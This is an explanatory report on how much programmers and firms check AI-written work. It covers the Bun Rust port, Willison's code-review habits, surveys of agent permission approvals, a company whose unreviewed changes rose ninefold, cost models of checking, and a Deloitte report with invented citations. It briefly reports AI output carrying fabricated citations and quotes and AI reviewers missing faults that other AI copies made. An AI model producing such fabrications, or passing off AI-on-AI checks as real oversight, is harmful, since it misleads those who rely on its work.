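Anthropic put the Rust version into Claude Code on 17 June, two months before it was ready for general release. Start-up became about 10% faster on Linux, but otherwise "barely anyone noticed", according to Sumner. In July, Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files from Bun in the copy of Claude Code on his computer, which confirms that ordinary users were running the port. A serious fault in something so widely used would probably have caused complaints. But Claude Code is only one application and uses only part of Bun, and the report that barely anyone noticed comes from the company that made the change.

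Prisma, a database company that runs its customers' programs on Bun, provided evidence from outside Anthropic. It had two problems with the Zig version. First, when a program repeatedly read the same stored file, memory use passed 900 MiB after about 96 reads and kept climbing until the system killed the program. The Rust version stayed at or below about 118 MiB through 4,096 reads. Second, after Prisma paused an idle program and later resumed it, Bun still treated its dead database connections as live, so new queries waited forever. With the Rust version, the connections recovered.

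Prisma launched a public trial of its service on the unfinished Rust version because that build had passed its tests and seemed a better choice than the one that had failed them. Prisma claims only that the failures it kept hitting had gone away, and says the unsafe code still needs an audit and the translated code still needs review. Its tests also can't separate the effect of Rust from that of other repairs in the same build.

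A stable release, Bun 1.4, came out on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. The announcement, *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026), mentions the rewrite only briefly, after a long list of new features. It reports that Claude Code's typical processor use fell from 5.8% to 2.5%, but attributes the drop to changes in how Bun manages memory and timers, which the team might also have made in Zig. Kelley raised the same objection about the smaller program files that Sumner had advertised in July.

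### What another project would need

Gergely thinks other teams could repeat the port if they had a motivated engineer who knew the code very well, an extremely thorough set of tests, and money to spend on a model without knowing how well it would work. Mitchell Hashimoto, a programmer he quotes, considers $165,000 an incredible deal and says Fable works best on hard, focused tasks with a clear measure of success.

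A translated program is easier to check than most work because it can be compared with the original. Some people dismiss the port as easy because Claude had the old program to copy. Paul Dix, whom Willison quotes, replies that a model can produce very complex software whenever somebody can build a system to verify it. But Bun's developers had spent five years building their tests before Claude translated any code. Mollick's research tool, Concord, had no older version to match. Someone commissioning a new program has to decide what counts as correct and write tests for it, and if the model writes both the program and the tests, it can build the same misunderstanding into both.

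## How much of the code do programmers still read?

Simon Willison has 25 years' experience as a software engineer and publishes tools other people depend on. In May 2026 he admitted that he no longer reviews every line his coding agents write, even for software in real use. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, Willison (2026) called this upsetting because he had long insisted on keeping the two apart.

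In "vibe coding", a person asks an AI for a program, tries it out, and never looks at the code. Willison thought this was fine for a personal tool whose bugs hurt nobody else, but grossly irresponsible for software that handles other people's information. In what he calls agentic engineering, an agent writes the code, and a professional who understands security and maintenance makes sure it is good. The clearest difference between the two had been that the professional read the code.

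He stopped reading code that he expected to be right. His example is an endpoint, an address where one program can ask another for data. He knows Claude Code will write a simple one correctly and add tests and documentation if he asks. But even a simple endpoint can have a fault that its tests miss. One that returns a customer's orders might pass every test and still show them to anyone who types in that customer's number, because neither the brief nor the tests mentioned permissions. A programmer who read the 20 lines of code would have a good chance of noticing that nothing checks who is asking.

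### Relying on another team

Willison found some reassurance in his time as an engineering manager, when he depended on software built by other teams. If another team gave him an image-resizing service, he would read the documentation, resize some images and build his own features on top. He would look at the code only if something seemed wrong. He now treats agents much the same way.

The comparison works for parts of a program that are easy to judge without reading the code. For example, anyone can see when an image is the wrong size. Large programs contain many such parts, and no programmer has read all the code their own work depends on.

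The comparison with another team fails, as Willison says himself, because people on another team answer for what they build, and bad work would damage their reputation. Claude Code has no professional reputation to lose and can't be accountable. It has done many simple jobs correctly for him, which is some evidence that it will do the next one correctly, but that record covers only the faults he has noticed. He worries about the "normalization of deviance", in which people get used to skipping a precaution because nothing has gone wrong. An agent that puts a serious fault into one change in 200 still has about a 61% chance of making 100 changes without one.

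Another team also usually includes somebody who has read the code and can explain how the image service works if it fails at night. When the agent's endpoint fails, the programmer who opens the file may be the first person to read it.

Judging software by its appearance has become harder too. Willison used to take a hundred recorded changes, a good introductory page and thorough tests as signs that somebody had put care into a project. He can now produce all of these in half an hour, and he can't tell by looking whether even his own projects were made with care. He puts more value on somebody having used the software, ideally every day for two weeks. That much use would probably expose an image service that crashes, but it might not expose the faulty endpoint, since honest customers have no reason to type in someone else's number.

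### Other ways to check

By August, Willison sounded less guilty. In a note collected in *64 posts tagged “agentic-engineering”* (Willison, 2026), he wrote that the key skill is to instruct an agent confidently and then confirm that it made the change correctly. That sometimes means reading every line, but he thinks reading has never been the most effective way to validate a change.

He gives no data for this. The Bun port supports his view, because reviewing agents checked every line and still missed faults that appeared only when people ran the released version. The endpoint counts against it, because the missing permission check is easy to see in the code, but a test will find it only if somebody thinks to write that test. Reading and testing find different faults, so a programmer who stops reading needs another way to find the faults that testing misses.

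Willison has written a command that lets an agent record a video of its work in a web browser. The video can prove that a feature works, at least in the cases the agent filmed. Anthropic goes much further. In September, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, wrote that production code by Claude should meet a higher standard than code by a person, in a passage Willison quotes. Cherny listed automatic style rules, large numbers of tests, daily tests with random input, and automated reviews of code and security. Few programmers working alone have all of these checks, and in some of them, as in the Bun port, Claude reviews code that Claude wrote.

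Willison went back to human reviewers for a security problem. After Sevban Dönmez reported issues in Datasette, Willison's tool for publishing databases, Willison and the programmer Alex Garcia had three frontier models audit it. The two then spent almost a week working on the fixes and reviewing them. For most issues, one of them had a test written that exposed the fault and the other produced the fix, so two people looked at each one.

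Programmers also read code to understand the system they work on. Armin Ronacher, another programmer whom Willison quotes, argues that having to read a colleague's code and ask about it was slow but showed both people whether they still agreed about how the system worked. Charity Majors, an engineer and writer on software operations, warns that teams that ship code faster than they can read it end up with systems nobody understands. Such a system may pass all its tests at release and still be hard to change a year later.

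### Developers who kept control

Willison is only one programmer, and Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, five months before his admission. Between August and October 2025, they watched 13 developers, each with at least three years' professional experience, work with agents on their own tasks for 45 minutes. They also surveyed 99 experienced developers found through AI-related projects on the code-sharing site GitHub.

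Eleven of the 13 developers controlled the design by writing the plan themselves or revising the agent's. Two of the plans had more than 70 steps, but the developers typically gave an agent about two steps per prompt. In the survey, half the respondents mentioned that they set the software's requirements and overall structure. On average, they changed the agent's code about half the time. Most of these people were directing their agents rather than commissioning a whole job.

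How much of the code the 13 developers read depended on how well they knew the subject. The nine working in their own field reviewed every change the agent made. The three working outside their field did not necessarily read the code, but they closely monitored the agent's decisions and what the program did, and two of them refused software packages that the agent tried to install. The other developer wrote his own code and used the agent mainly to explain the existing program. The developers best able to find faults in the agent's code therefore read all of it. Willison, however, skips code that he could easily have written himself, which is probably safer than skipping unfamiliar code because he knows what tends to go wrong in it.

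Anthropic employees described similar habits at about the same time. In *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August and interviewed 53 of them. Respondents used Claude in 59% of their work on average, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of it. This was the lowest of five answers in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, so it includes people who could delegate nothing as well as people who could delegate a fifth. Some may have taken "fully delegate" to mean no checking, and others light checking.

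Anthropic benefits if Claude looks capable, and its employees did not answer anonymously. Both facts would tend to lead employees to report more delegation, which makes their low figure for delegation more believable than the 50% productivity gain they also claimed.

Anthropic also analysed 200,000 transcripts of its employees' work with Claude Code, from February and August 2025. Between those months, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input in a session rose from 9.8 to 21.2 on average, and the number of human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Staff still said they checked the results, but they gave Claude less frequent direction while it worked.

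### More time checking, a smaller share read

The best evidence on how programmers divide their time comes from two surveys of professional software engineers, in October 2024 and April 2025, reported in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026). The first survey had 158 eligible participants and the second had 101; 95 people took both. Participants rated whether AI made them spend less or more time on each of six tasks, on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no change.

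By the second survey, 82% said they spent less time writing code, and 2% said they spent more. Reviewing was the only task with an average above 3, at 3.15. Among people who answered both surveys, no single task changed significantly. But when Vella and Blincoe compared designing, writing and restructuring code with reviewing, testing and debugging it, the balance moved towards checking by about a quarter of a point. They call the growing part of the job "supervisory engineering work", which covers directing the AI before and during the work as well as evaluating and correcting the result.

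A programmer can spend more time reading and still read a smaller share of the code. Willison describes going from 200 lines of code a day to 2,000. Suppose a programmer used to produce 200 lines a day and read them all in an hour. If her output rises to 2,000 lines and she reads for two hours at the same speed, she reads 400 lines, or a fifth of the code.

Many programmers seem to be in roughly her position. In a survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents. More than half found it difficult to review large changes, or to spot problems in code that looked plausible.

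Supervision also includes a lot besides reading. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers work with agents for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw how they supervised the work. The researchers started from Thomas Sheridan's framework for people in charge of autopilots and industrial robots, which has five stages: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. Their version for coding agents has seven: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching, fixing code by hand and updating "assets". Assets are reusable instructions, which let a developer who keeps correcting the same mistake write the correction down once for future jobs.

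The stages form loops because a developer who finds a fault in review may instruct the agent again and then have to check the new result. Park and colleagues also applied the framework to Reddit discussions, where developers managed the work by putting more effort into planning, having other agents do some of the supervision, and reusing their instructions. Each of these can save a person some reading later. The study does not measure how much code developers read at the review stage or how many faults they catch.

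### Approving what an agent does

A programmer who reads every line of the finished code still has not seen everything the agent did. While it works, an agent may read a file of passwords, delete data or send information to an outside service without leaving a trace in the code. Agents therefore often ask for permission before they act. Wu and colleagues asked developers about these requests as well as about code review.

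The survey ran in August and September 2026. Of its 583 submissions, 203 remained after the removal of incomplete, duplicate, rushed and suspicious ones. The respondents lived in 25 countries, mostly in the United States, and half used agents daily. 52% said they carefully read most or all of the code that agents write. Of these careful reviewers, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers, a gap small enough to be chance. Among all respondents, 36% often approved access to the internet or to connected tools without looking closely, the highest share for any type of action. The lowest was 21%, for reading passwords and other sensitive files.

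Knowing the risks did not make people more careful. Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests.

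Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, from February 2026, uses records of what users did rather than their own accounts. It covers people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. That is nearly double the rate, although The Decoder wrote that they didn't intervene much more often.

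These two trends are compatible, because a user who no longer approves each action has to interrupt the agent to stop a bad one. The product required approval for every action by default at the time, so some of the rise in automatic approval may just be users changing their settings. An interruption shows that a user was paying attention at that moment, but little about how much of the code they read.

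Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission requests and suggested that many were clicking by reflex. Anthropic was promoting a feature that replaces most of these requests with an automatic check, so it had a reason to make the requests look useless. Even a careful user would approve nearly all of them if nearly all were harmless. But a plan gives users something they can judge, and the same announcement reports that they rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them.

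On 14 August, in the middle of Wu and colleagues' survey, the automatic check became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans. Most of their respondents (79%) used Claude Code. Surveys about permission requests will now be harder to interpret, because many users will rarely see a request.

### Why the findings differ

Distinguishing control over the software from reading its code resolves much of the apparent conflict between Willison and Huang's developers. Willison still decides what to build and how to test it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) suggests that this division of labour is normal. Anthropic had a model classify the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it, such as which files to change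 and what code to write. The study excludes jobs that ran without a person present, so the human share of decisions across all use is probably lower. Huang's developers made a much larger share of the decisions about how to do the work, at least while researchers were observing them.

The studies also cover a period in which the tools changed a great deal.

| Study | When the data come from | Main tools or models | What it recorded |
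|---|---|---|---|
| Vella and Blincoe | October 2024 and April 2025 | GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT | Engineers' estimates of their time |
| Anthropic, on its staff | February and August 2025 | Claude Code; by August, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | Survey answers, interviews and transcripts |
| Huang and colleagues | August to October 2025 | Mostly Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 in the observed sessions | Behaviour in 45-minute sessions and survey answers |
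| Anthropic, on decisions | October 2025 to April 2026 | Claude Code | A model's reading of transcripts |
| Wu and colleagues | August and September 2026 | Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, OpenAI Codex | Survey answers |

Huang and colleagues watched a handful of professional developers in autumn 2025, and all nine who were working in their own field reviewed every change. A year later, only 52% of survey respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code. The two groups are hard to compare, because the survey included interns and freelancers and relied on their own accounts. The transcripts from Anthropic's staff are better evidence of change, because they come from one company using one product six months apart. They show people steering less, which is not quite the same as reading less. Better models probably explain part of the difference, but habits can also change as people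 get used to a tool. No study has asked the same developers how much code they read before and after a new model arrived.

The kind of task clearly matters. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 33 developers called agents suitable for simple tasks and one called them unsuitable, while for complex tasks three called them suitable and 16 unsuitable. Willison's endpoint is a simple task in this sense. Wu and colleagues found that differences between activities such as testing and planning explained only about 2% of the variation in how much autonomy developers gave their agents, while differences between developers explained about 28%. Comparing broad activities may hide the effect of difficulty, though, because a test can be trivial or very hard to write. The differences between developers also mean that two programmers may supervise the same job quite differently, which averages like those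 in Anthropic's usage data conceal.

Developers say that stakes matter too. Eight people in the survey by Huang and colleagues called agents unsuitable for high-stakes or privacy-sensitive work, and nobody called them suitable. Half the respondents to the later survey required extra human review for high-risk changes. Willison's week on security fixes fits this pattern. But for six of the seven types of action, the 65 respondents who worked on systems that could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved them without close review more often than other developers did. They may have had stronger safeguards, or checked the code more carefully afterwards.

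Self-reports can't establish how much of the code programmers read. In a trial cited by Wu and colleagues, experienced programmers thought AI had made them faster when they had taken 19% longer, and people may misjudge their own care just as badly. Programmers are also probably more careful than usual while being watched for 45 minutes. Public records of code review avoid these problems but have others. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that studies drawing largely on the same dataset reach opposite conclusions about review effort, depending on which agents and projects they include. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code, but comments don't show how much of the code reviewers read.

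None of these studies measured what share of the lines a person had read. A code editor could record which files a developer opened and for how long, which would at least identify code that nobody had looked at. Those records would not show whether someone who scrolled through the endpoint had noticed the missing permission check.

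## A firm that asked for twice the output, and the economics of checking

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. By April 2026 each active developer was proposing 2.09 times as many changes to the code as before the announcement. The company's reviewers could not keep up, and no person reviewed nearly a third of the changes.

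He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at an unnamed company that makes customer-support software, and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before somebody merges it into the main version. The company paid for the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code without limiting their use, shared its records, and took no part in the analysis. The records show who used AI and how much, but not whether developers directed the model or commissioned whole jobs from it.

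### How much of the doubling came from AI

The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Other things besides AI use also changed in between, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the month they first used AI. They then divided the growth in that output by the growth among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Suppose Anna starts using AI and goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26, while those coworkers go from 20 to 22. Her output has grown by a factor of 1.3 and theirs by 1.1, so the estimated effect of AI is 1.3/1.1, a gain of about 18%.

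Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and this version is "staggered" because people start using AI at different times. It assumes that without AI, Anna's output would have changed as her colleagues' did. Developers' output wasn't trending upward before they started using AI, which supports the assumption. But an eager developer might have started using AI and changed other habits in the same month, and the method can't separate the effects of the two.

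Output barely moved when the company announced its target. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. By the main estimate, AI use had multiplied output by 1.46 by April 2026, and the rest of the 2.09-fold increase reflects company-wide trends. The 1.46 is uncertain. Two stricter methods, which compare developers only with people who had not yet taken up AI, put the average gain at about 14% and 18%, and neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use, but they too are more confident that AI raised output than they are about how much.

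Developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pull requests to meet the target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and bug fixes and new features increased faster than the total. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't establish that the added code was worth having, since AI may write more lines for the same job.

### What happened to review

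The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

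The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. The table applies them to 100 pull requests at the start and 310 later, so its figures are approximate.

| Human review | Before the mandate | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

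People commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose ninefold. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment. The records don't show whether reviewers read those changes carefully, or at all, before approving them.

Waiting times rose during 2025 and then recovered. At the worst point, the slowest tenth of pull requests took more than about 66 hours from the first recorded change to the merge. But among pull requests that received a reviewer's comment, the slowest tenth still took more than about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. The company had sent a smaller share of its changes through careful review rather than making that review faster.

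### What merge and revert rates can show

If the extra code had been bad, reviewers should have rejected more of it. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, but it fell from 91% to 85%, so the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%. After they controlled for author, month and size of change, pull requests the company had labelled as AI-made merged as often as the others. However, a merge only shows that a reviewer or an automated system accepted the change, and the company had relaxed that check.

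Reverts, which undo an earlier change, are better evidence because they come later. Their share of all pull requests fell slightly. He and colleagues also checked how often developers merged a change and then opened a bug fix in the same part of the company's code within a week. Developers did this 5.3 percentage points more often after merging an AI-labelled change than after merging a change without the label. But they also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often, so the extra bug fixes mostly reflect a higher overall level of activity.

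These results make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely. They are weaker evidence about hidden errors, because developers revert a change only after someone notices the fault. The endpoint that shows a customer's orders to strangers would have been merged normally and left in place until someone noticed the exposure. The study by He and colleagues had no data on security incidents or on how hard the code had become to maintain.

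They call their estimates an upper bound, meaning that an average company should expect less. This firm was enthusiastic about AI, put no limit on spending and had a lot of new code. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older ones, the gain was about 12% and could have been due to chance, so a bank with forty-year-old systems has little reason to expect its output to double.

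### From written code to released software

After a change is merged, more work remains before it becomes part of a product that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, using public records and confidential data from Microsoft, which owns the site. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active a year earlier, because people who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately.

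Autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents together raised the number of commits (recorded sets of code changes) by about 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and the number of releases by 30%. Interactive agents alone raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. In four large app marketplaces, more new apps appeared from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase.

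Some of the shrinkage comes from how the study measures output. AI tends to write longer code, which inflates the number of lines. The release figure leaves out autonomous agents, which can't issue releases, and covers only the first 30 weeks after adoption. The study also excludes most software that companies write for their own use. Still, the gain shrank at almost every stage, and longer code can't explain why pull requests rose three times as much as releases.

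Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with an economic model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with further effort, such as review. Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by A and the effort at the next stage stays the same. The next stage's output then grows by a factor of

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

Here θ measures how much the next stage depends on what it receives, and ρ how easily extra input can replace effort. Their results fit a ρ of −3, meaning extra input replaces effort poorly. If θ is one half, a value chosen only for illustration, twice as much code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited amount raises it by 26%.

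In this model, AI output that needs human review is worthless until a person reviews it. The company that wanted to double its output got around this limit by merging many changes after only an automated review. This immediately raised the number of merged changes, but their value depends on how many faults the automated reviewers caught, which He and colleagues could not measure.

The two studies also differ on why the gain grows over time. He and colleagues link it to accumulated use, but they could not separate the effect of use from that of better models, because a made-up release date in August 2025 appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Demirer and colleagues followed people who took up Claude Code in its first three weeks. These users' gain levelled off, then rose sharply when Opus 4.5 came out, which suggests that better models mattered more than practice.

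### Colleagues who redo the work

The work of checking AI output extends beyond software. An essay in Social Europe cites an unnamed poll of more than 2,000 American workers, in which 57% of managers said they had fixed or redone work for which a colleague had relied too heavily on AI. The numbers match Founder Reports' *AI in the Workplace Report* (2026), a survey of 2,078 workers recruited in April through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies. Among all respondents, 45% said they had done this, and 77% said they review a colleague's work more carefully when they know AI was involved.

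The share of people who have fixed or redone such work rises with rank, from 38% of staff without management duties to 63% of vice-presidents and top executives. Founder Reports' *AI Is Quietly Adding to Your Manager's Workload* (2026) attributes this to managers' responsibility for their teams' results and to the expertise needed to spot a mistake that looks right. Managers also see more people's work, which would raise their figure even if they were no better at finding faults. These percentages don't show how often people redo work, which matters because at companies that require AI use, 73% of workers had fixed or redone such work but only 17% said they did so regularly.

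Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) drew on a better sample, a panel of 1,106 workers recruited through randomly selected addresses. These workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and heavily reworked or mostly redid only 5%. About one in six tasks done with AI took longer than before.

The surveys conflict less than they appear to. If 5% of outputs need heavy reworking, someone who receives a dozen has a 46% chance of getting at least one that does. The surveys also asked different people, with Epoch AI asking workers about AI output in their own tasks and Founder Reports asking about work that came from a colleague. A worker can accept a draft with minor edits and pass its faults on to the manager.

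*AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* cites a survey by the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford researchers that gives a rough estimate of this second burden. People who received poor AI-made work took almost two hours to deal with each instance. According to Fortune (2025), one project manager told the researchers that she had redone such work herself because it came from her supervisor and she felt uncomfortable complaining. The supervisor saved time, but no measure of the supervisor's productivity would include the project manager's extra hours.

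### Two costs that move at different speeds

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a theory around this imbalance. They expect the cost of automating a task to fall exponentially as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of checking the result falls much more slowly, because checking depends on human time and experience and some mistakes take a long time to show. The gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore keeps widening.

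The theory fits the order in which AI products caught on. Chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds, came first. Longer jobs take more effort to check, but competition still pushes companies to use agents for them. Catalini and colleagues call work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to check the "Runaway Risk Zone". A company that skips the check keeps the savings, while customers or the public may bear much of the loss if something goes wrong, a cost economists call an externality.

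The argument assumes that automation keeps getting cheaper faster than checking does, and that good checks depend on people, whose hours are limited. It also assumes that companies can escape part of the loss from their errors, which depends partly on the law, and that AI reviewers can't replace human ones. Catalini and colleagues argue that having AI check AI produces false confidence, because the two systems share blind spots.

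The spending at He's company fits the first assumption only loosely. Claude Code cost the company $856 per developer in April 2026, up from $42 the previous July. But over 44.3 pull requests, that is about $19 each, which would buy very little of an engineer's time.

### When commissioning pays

Suppose a task takes an expert eight hours. Briefing an agent takes half an hour and checking the result takes an hour and a half. 30% of the results are faulty. The check catches 80% of these, and the expert then does those jobs again by hand. The expected cost in hours is

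0.5 + 1.5 + (0.30 × 0.80 × 8) + (0.30 × 0.20 × L) = 3.92 + 0.06L

where L is the average loss from a hidden error, converted into hours of the expert's time. Doing the task by hand costs eight hours. Commissioning therefore pays if L is below (8 − 3.92)/0.06, or 68 hours.

If the finance manager's time is worth £100 an hour, the £60,000 interest error in the cash forecast is equivalent to 600 hours of her work, far above the limit. But most hidden errors are smaller. If one in ten is as bad as this and the rest do no harm, the average loss is 60 hours and commissioning the forecast is barely worthwhile. If one in eight is that bad, the average loss is 75 hours and she should do the forecast herself. Few people know their own rate of serious errors precisely enough to distinguish between these two cases.

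Now suppose the task takes 80 hours, with the same brief and the same share of faulty results. The expert spends eight hours checking, which is longer than before but a smaller part of the job, and catches only half the faulty results.

| | 8-hour task | 80-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing | 0.5 hours | 0.5 hours |
| Checking | 1.5 hours | 8 hours |
| Redoing the faulty results caught, on average | 1.92 hours | 12 hours |
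| Expected time | 3.92 hours | 20.5 hours |
| Chance of a hidden error | 6% | 15% |
| Commissioning pays if the loss is below | 68 hours | about 397 hours |
| That limit as a multiple of the task | 8.5 | 5.0 |

Commissioning the longer job saves almost 60 hours, compared with about four for the shorter one. But a smaller loss, relative to the job's size, would be enough to make it not worth commissioning, and mistakes in large jobs often cause larger losses.

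The weaker check causes this, not the task's length alone. If the expert spent 15 hours checking, the same proportion as in the short task, and again caught 80%, the expected time would be 34.7 hours and the limit about 755 hours. The extra seven hours of checking and the resulting rework are worthwhile if a hidden error would lose more than about 158 hours. An expert with twice as many results to review may not have time for the extra checking.

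### When skipping the check pays

Without a check, the eight-hour task takes half an hour for the brief plus 0.3L. This option takes the least time if a hidden error would waste less than about 14 hours, so it is reasonable to accept an unchecked draft of an internal newsletter. If the error would waste between 14 and 68 hours, the expert should commission the work and check it. Above 68 hours, the expert should do it by hand.

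A company has an incentive to skip the check when somebody else bears part of the loss. Suppose a hidden error wastes 100 hours, of which the company that made it loses ten and its customers lose 90. Skipping the check takes the company 0.5 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.5 hours, compared with about 4.5 if it checks and eight if it works by hand. When the customers' hours are included, the total for skipping the check is 30.5 hours, and working by hand has the lowest total. The company's calculation is correct for its own hours but leaves out the 90 that its customers lose.

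A better model changes the limits considerably. If only 10% of results are faulty and the expert checks as well as before, the share of results with a hidden error falls from 6% to 2%, and commissioning the short task is worthwhile as long as a hidden error loses no more than 268 hours. But according to the Social Europe essay, an editor who finds nothing wrong for a month stops reading closely. If the expert's check now catches only 40% of the faults, the share of results with a hidden error returns to 6%, even though the model is much better.

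### Cheaper checks by machine

The weakest part of the theory is its assumption that good checks need people. Checking a Lean proof or running Bun's tests takes very little of anyone's time, although the tests took years to build. In work like this, the cost of checking can fall almost as fast as the cost of doing the job.

Catalini and colleagues also think the problem can be eased. They want companies to invest in records of what agents do and in reliable reference data for testing the results, and they want governments to treat such tools as public goods. So the widening gap they forecast depends on this investment falling behind.

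For most professional work, the available machine check is another AI model. Suppose its adversarial review takes none of the expert's time and catches half the faults that the expert's own check misses. Hidden errors in the eight-hour task then fall from 6% to 3%, and the limit rises from 68 hours to 128. If the model catches only faults that the expert would have found anyway, the limit stays at 68 hours. The Bun port gives some reason to worry about this, because reviewing copies of Claude passed mistranslations that another copy had made.

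If the machine check replaces the expert's check and catches half of all faults, the expected time falls from 3.92 hours to 1.7, but the chance of a hidden error rises from 6% to 15% and the limit drops to 42 hours. At He's company, automated review replaced part of the human review, which was a step in this direction. The move may have been sensible for minor changes. To find out, the company could ask experts to review a random sample of the changes that only a machine had checked and count the faults it missed.

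So the theory holds best where a machine can give an opinion on the work but can't establish whether the work is right. This was true of both the Boston Consulting Group recommendations and the agents' machine-learning papers. An automated reviewer makes it easier to run a check on such work, but someone still has to find out how good the check is.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The example treats a result as either faulty or fine. A real report may contain ten small faults, and an expert who finds one will probably look harder for the others. The expert may also repair a caught fault in half an hour instead of starting again, which reduces the time commissioning takes. But checks also raise false alarms, and ruling them out takes time.

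The example also assumes that experts working by hand never make mistakes, and anyone who assumes this will commission too little AI work. If the expert leaves a hidden error of the same kind in 5% of jobs done by hand, including those redone after a check, the limit for the short task rises from 68 hours to about 185.

When a check finds a fault, the expert can also ask the agent to try again. If each attempt is equally likely to be faulty, and the agent keeps trying until a result passes, the expected time falls to about 2.5 hours because the expert never redoes the work. But each new attempt is another chance for the check to miss a fault, so hidden errors rise from 6% to 7.9%.

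The formula uses the average loss, which can hide a small chance of ruin that a cautious company would weigh more heavily. It also leaves out what the expert learns by doing the work, which may be what makes the next check effective.

OpenAI's 2025 paper on GDPval, a test of AI models on professional tasks from 44 occupations, includes a similar formula for the time a task takes when a person reviews the model's work and redoes it if necessary:

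M + R + (1 − w)H

M is the model's working time, R is the review time, w is the chance that the result is good enough, and H is the time a person needs for the whole task. If M is negligible, the formula gives 1.5 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.9 hours for the short task, almost the same as 3.92. The match is a coincidence, because OpenAI's formula has no term for writing the brief and assumes that the person redoes every faulty result, so no hidden errors remain to be counted.

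For the 80-hour task it gives 8 + 0.3 × 80 = 32 hours, well above the 20.5 in the table. The table's number is lower because the expert's check misses half the faulty results, and nobody spends time redoing those. A company that compared the two checks by hours worked would conclude that the worse one was more efficient. A target of merged pull requests has the same flaw, because it counts a change the same whether or not anyone has read it.

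## Who answers for work that a model prepared?

A firm that skips a check can leave its customers with most of the loss. Professional signatures are an old protection against this. When a lawyer signs a brief or a consulting firm puts its name on a report, readers who can't check the work know who will answer for it. AI has strained this arrangement in a consultants' report to the Australian government and in court filings that cite nonexistent cases. Where the cause is known, the errors came from small jobs such as completing footnotes or finding precedents. Anyone with a library catalogue or a legal database could have found most of these errors.

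### An audit that cited books nobody wrote

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the computer system that automatically penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. Deloitte had to compare the system's code with the law and the department's policies. The review cost A$440,000, and the final report is dated 4 July 2025.

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that a Deloitte report for the Australian government credited his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford with a book he had never heard of, which she had not written. He found up to 20 errors in the report and alerted the media, according to The Independent's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*. The report also contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court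 judge. Rudge considered this more serious because a government department was relying on the report to learn whether it was obeying the law.

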